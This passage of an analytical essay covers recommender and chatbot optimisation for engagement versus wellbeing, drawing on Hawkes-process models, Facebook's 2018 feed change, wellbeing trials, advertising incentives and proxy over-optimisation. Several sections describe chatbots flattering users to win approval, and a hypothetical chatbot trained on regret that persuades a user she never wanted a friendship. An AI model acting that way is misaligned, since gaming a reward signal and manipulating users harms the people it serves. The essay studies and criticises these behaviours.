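In *System-2 Recommenders*, Meta researchers Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to separate the reasons users return to a platform. They start from the two selves in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, and add the assumption that a session which merely hooked a user makes her likelier to return for a short while, while a session she valued does so for much longer. A platform could then learn what she values from late returns, without relying on how long she stayed.

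In their model, the rate at which a person visits at any moment is

μ + the sum, over all past sessions, of (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here μ is the rate of visits that would happen anyway, and s is the time since each session. Each session triggers an average of α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through value. The effect of impulse fades at rate β₁, and the effect of value fades at the slower rate β₂. Statisticians call this model a *Hawkes process* and also use it for earthquakes, where one shock temporarily makes others more likely.

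In an invented example where β₁ is 4 per day and β₂ is 0.1 per day, half of the impulsive returns come within about four hours and half of the others within a week.

| Session | α₁ | α₂ | Visits it triggers within a day | Visits it triggers later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrels between strangers | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| News from a local choir | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

Each session triggers half a visit on average, so a count of visits over several months would rate them equally, while a count over one day would rate the quarrels higher. The method compares the timing of returns after many different sessions, estimates which features of the content are associated with late returns, and ranks posts by those features.

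Agarwal and colleagues prove that the timing of visits is enough to separate the two effects if they fade at different rates and the user sees sufficiently varied content. In simulations, ranking by estimated value got the highest possible score, while ranking by engagement got close to half of it even when the user's impulses were only slightly at odds with what she valued. But they generated the data from their own model, so the simulations show only that the method works if people behave as the model assumes.

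Real feeds would also break some of the conditions. The proof requires that what a person sees doesn't depend on when she visited before, but feeds constantly adapt to their users. One set of simulations used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single user. Someone who opened an app 20 times a day would need about 140 years to produce that many sessions. A company could pool data from similar people, but it would then be inferring what one person values from what others do.

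The assumption about time is a bigger problem for the woman's need. Agarwal and colleagues say that they don't model long-term addiction, in which a person keeps returning regardless of her experience on the platform. If past sessions have built up a lasting habit, or if loneliness brings the woman back five days after a comforting evening, the method will count her late return as evidence of value. They expect the method to point in the right direction on average, because other studies have found that value and long-term retention are correlated. That may well be true for a news app, but it is less certain for an app that people use because they are lonely.

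### Facebook's change of weights

Facebook tried to bring its feed closer to a need using the kinds of signal it already had. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. According to leaked documents reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, the company gave a like 1 point, a reaction or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment 30, and adjusted the points for how close the people were.

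Some of this would have suited the woman in the new city. Extra weight for exchanges between friends would have moved her former colleague's photograph up her feed, as X's bonus for replies between people who follow each other did in the earlier example. But bitter arguments also produce long comments, and the formula couldn't distinguish them from friendly exchanges.

Facebook compared users who had the change with a group from which it had withheld the change. The number who reported the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Later measurements showed no significant change, or barely any, in whether people were satisfied with their feed, found it relevant and saw people who mattered to them. In a survey of 100,000 people, Facebook found no difference in general wellbeing after six months. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey would usually have detected a difference of 0.02 standard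 deviations, so the change probably had very little effect on the average user's wellbeing.

The comparison leaves out how other people responded to the new ranking. According to the Wall Street Journal, political parties in Europe told Facebook they had shifted towards negative posts because these now did better. Everyone would have seen more of these posts, including people whose feeds Facebook hadn't changed. In 2021 the company stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher.

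Facebook hoped to encourage "meaningful" interactions, but it still measured comments, reactions and reshares. The episode is good evidence that new weights on the same actions may hardly affect users' well-being. Facebook could also have tested a formula with much more weight on friends and none on reshares, which might have had a larger effect.

### Measuring whether people are better off

A company could measure the outcome itself instead of a substitute. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to a ranking usually move broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, a company would need about 6,300 people in each group, and for an effect of 0.02, about 39,000. Large platforms have enough users for this, but would have to persuade them to answer questions months later.

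Narrower outcomes are easier to change than general wellbeing. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2%, but general wellbeing didn't change. One platform at the workshop had found that it could protect teenagers from unwanted contact with strangers but could hardly raise their general wellbeing. An average effect of 1% might also come from a 10% effect on a tenth of users and none on the rest. The most useful study for the woman in the new city would therefore measure loneliness among people who say they came for company.

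Developers of chatbots could go further and train on such outcomes. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that companies should offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing. Companies would still train on immediate approval for tasks such as coding and summarising. The paper's example of where approval fails is someone who keeps asking whether a love interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer on any given night, but weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the situation.

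They describe three possible training signals, which differ mainly in cost. The examples in the table apply them to the woman's quarrel with her colleague.

| Signal | Example | Cost and main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features of a single reply that psychologists link to wellbeing | The reply asks her how he may have seen it | Cheapest, but researchers must first show that the feature leads to better outcomes |
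| A model that predicts the eventual outcome from part of a conversation | After five messages, the model estimates whether she will make up with him | More expensive, and someone still has to decide which outcome counts |
| A comparison of whole conversations by what happened later | Weeks afterwards, she reports whether she regrets what she did | Most expensive, because the company has to follow people up |

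The third signal is closest to the need but the hardest to learn from. If the woman has talked to the chatbot on thirty evenings and reports in May that she is less lonely, the company can't tell which replies helped, or whether the choir did. Researchers call this the *credit-assignment problem*. People who answer a follow-up may also differ from those who ignore it.

A chatbot could learn to lower regret without improving anyone's life. Suppose it advises the woman to ring her colleague, and he is rude to her. She may regret the call even though the advice was good. Training on regret could then teach the chatbot to recommend staying at home, or to persuade her afterwards that she never wanted the friendship. To detect this, someone would have to compare her reports with other evidence, such as how many people she saw that month.

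Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups could invade people's privacy, so they propose that companies collect only a little information, and only from users who agree. To address paternalism, they would let users override the chatbot or switch the mode off, though they concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. They haven't trained a model in this way, so it is unknown whether users would choose the mode or benefit from it. They cite a study by Luettgau and co-authors in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but their wellbeing didn't improve, a result that a company would have considered a success if it had counted only how often users took the chatbot's advice.

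Harm can also appear only after a study's follow-up has ended. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first made them more productive and then gradually eroded their expertise. Denton and colleagues, who work mostly at Google, use "alignment myopia" to mean training on immediate preferences and neglecting delayed effects like this. They point out that such evidence usually arrives after developers have built a model and seldom influences the next one. They also warn that chatbot companies could claim to optimise for wellbeing but still measure retention, as recommender companies have mostly done with "long-term value".

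### Letting users set the goal

Most of these methods require the company to work out what users need. It could instead let them say so by choosing topics, hiding posts or setting a time limit. But the platforms at the workshop reported that, apart from following accounts, at most a few percent of their users used such controls.

Low use of a setting doesn't show that people are content without it. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts on posts, 0.72% did. When it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. So the default determined what about a third of users saw. Neither figure measures how many people wanted the counts hidden, because many probably never thought about it.

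The few people who use controls can still improve the ranking for everyone else. Facebook trained a model to predict what each person would dislike, using clicks on the small "X" that removes a post. When the company added these predictions to the ranking, users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%. A platform has to watch for abuse, though, since some people report posts just to harm their opponents.

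Controls might be more useful if people could describe what they want in ordinary language, because no menu has a setting for "fewer arguments and more things I could go to near my flat". *CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes one way to steer a recommender system like this. Participants in the 2024 workshop found the idea promising but doubted that people who rarely press a button would write whole sentences. The software would also need to have enough information about each post to determine whether it fits the request.

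Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose a chatbot's role. A *concierge* does what the user asks, a *collaborator* thinks a problem through with her, and a *coach* challenges her when it matters and briefly explains why. The woman could choose the coach on a calm afternoon to decide in advance how the chatbot should answer at eleven at night. But if she can switch to the concierge in one tap, she may do so just when the coach would be most useful. Making the switch harder would help her keep to her earlier choice, but it would also make it harder for her to change her mind.

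What people ask for may also differ from what they need. Someone who feels lonely may ask for a warmer chatbot, but in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking chatbots had no clear benefit for emotional or social health over a month. Letting users set their own goals protects them well against a company that ignores what they want, but less well when they misjudge what would help them.

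### What companies say and how they earn money

A company also needs a reason to use a better signal when doing so reduces revenue. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it said that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This is a retention measure, and users can return for all the other reasons described above.

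OpenAI argued that its interests match its users' because people ChatGPT helps will stay subscribed for a long time. Subscriptions weaken the incentive to prolong conversations. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each conversation costs the company 2 cents to run. The company keeps $18 if she has 100 conversations and $16 if she has 200, so it earns more by solving her problem quickly, as long as she renews.

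With advertising, more use can bring more profit. If a free user's conversation costs 2 cents and brings in 3 cents from advertisements, the company makes a profit of $1 on 100 conversations and $2 on 200. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026. It said in its advertising principles that it doesn't optimise for time spent, that advertisements don't influence answers, and that it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reports that the company exempted its Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and promised to keep advertisements away from subjects such as mental health. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* adds that OpenAI didn't rule out extending advertisements to other paid plans.

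*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a chatbot to put accuracy before profit if its developer trained it to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI says it doesn't do this, but it could keep that promise and still gain from longer or more frequent conversations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have understood how advertising can reward poor service. PPC Land quotes him as saying in November 2025 that advertisements on a Google search are "dependent on Google doing badly". The Bing bug, which raised advertising revenue by making search results worse, is an extreme example of the same incentive.

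*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its chatbot Claude to behave, sets a stricter standard than whether users return. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted, caring friend is, and wants people to return because Claude adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. The document accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who wants working code may be happy never to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

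This is close to Harsanyi's idea of a true preference, and just as hard to measure. The constitution states what Anthropic intends, so it isn't evidence that Claude behaves this way or that users are better off. A company without advertisements may also still have an incentive to increase use. Anthropic charges other businesses for access to its models according to how much they use, and Anderson and colleagues count such pricing among the pressures that favour immediate satisfaction.

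Outsiders can only partly check these claims. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reports that the early trials had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but these are the company's own figures, and people can trust a product that doesn't help them. Independent researchers can test how a chatbot behaves, as Cheng and colleagues did with 11 models. Such tests can reveal flattery, but not whether the developer rewarded it. Anderson and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose what they optimise each mode for and to repeat the same tests after every major update.

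### Every new signal is a proxy too

The hardest objection to all these proposals is that each new signal corrects a fault in the previous one but has its own fault, which a system could exploit by optimising the signal hard enough. YouTube, for example, added watch time because clicks rewarded misleading titles. People also watch things they later regret, so it added surveys, but survey answers depend on the wording and leave out how the whole evening went. Even reports of loneliness are proxies, because a person can adapt to having few friends.

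The objection is right that no signal is safe to maximise without limit, but some signals are better than others. Suppose a signal equals the benefit to the user plus an error, and that the benefit and the error are independent and have equal variance. The signal's correlation with the benefit is then 0.71. Averaging four such signals raises the correlation to 0.89 if their errors are unrelated. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a formula for the minimum change in benefit when a system optimises a proxy. If the proxy improves by 1 standard deviation and the system's behaviour changes by 2 units, a company using one signal can be sure only that the benefit falls by no more than 0.59 standard deviations. With the average of four, it can be sure that the benefit rises by at least 0.12.

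Combining signals works only if they fail for different reasons. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery raised both people's ratings of the chatbot and their stated likelihood of using it again, so averaging the two would still reward flattery. A company would do better to add a measure that flattery doesn't improve, such as whether the woman and her colleague are on speaking terms a month later.

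A company with only one signal can optimise it less hard. If it stops when the proxy has improved by 0.5 and behaviour has changed by 0.6 units, the same formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.11. PEAR, the policy that shows each user a mixed pair of items early on, suggests that a company can sometimes help users a good deal while losing very little engagement.

The company should also keep at least one measure of the outcome out of training. It could leave a random group of users on the old version and, some months later, ask the users in both groups who came for companionship how lonely they are. Because no system has optimised for these answers, they can show when a rise in survey scores or retention has stopped helping anyone. If the company tries fifty versions and launches whichever scores best on this check, it is optimising for the check too, and the best score may be partly luck.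 Testing that version again on new users would show how much of the improvement was real.
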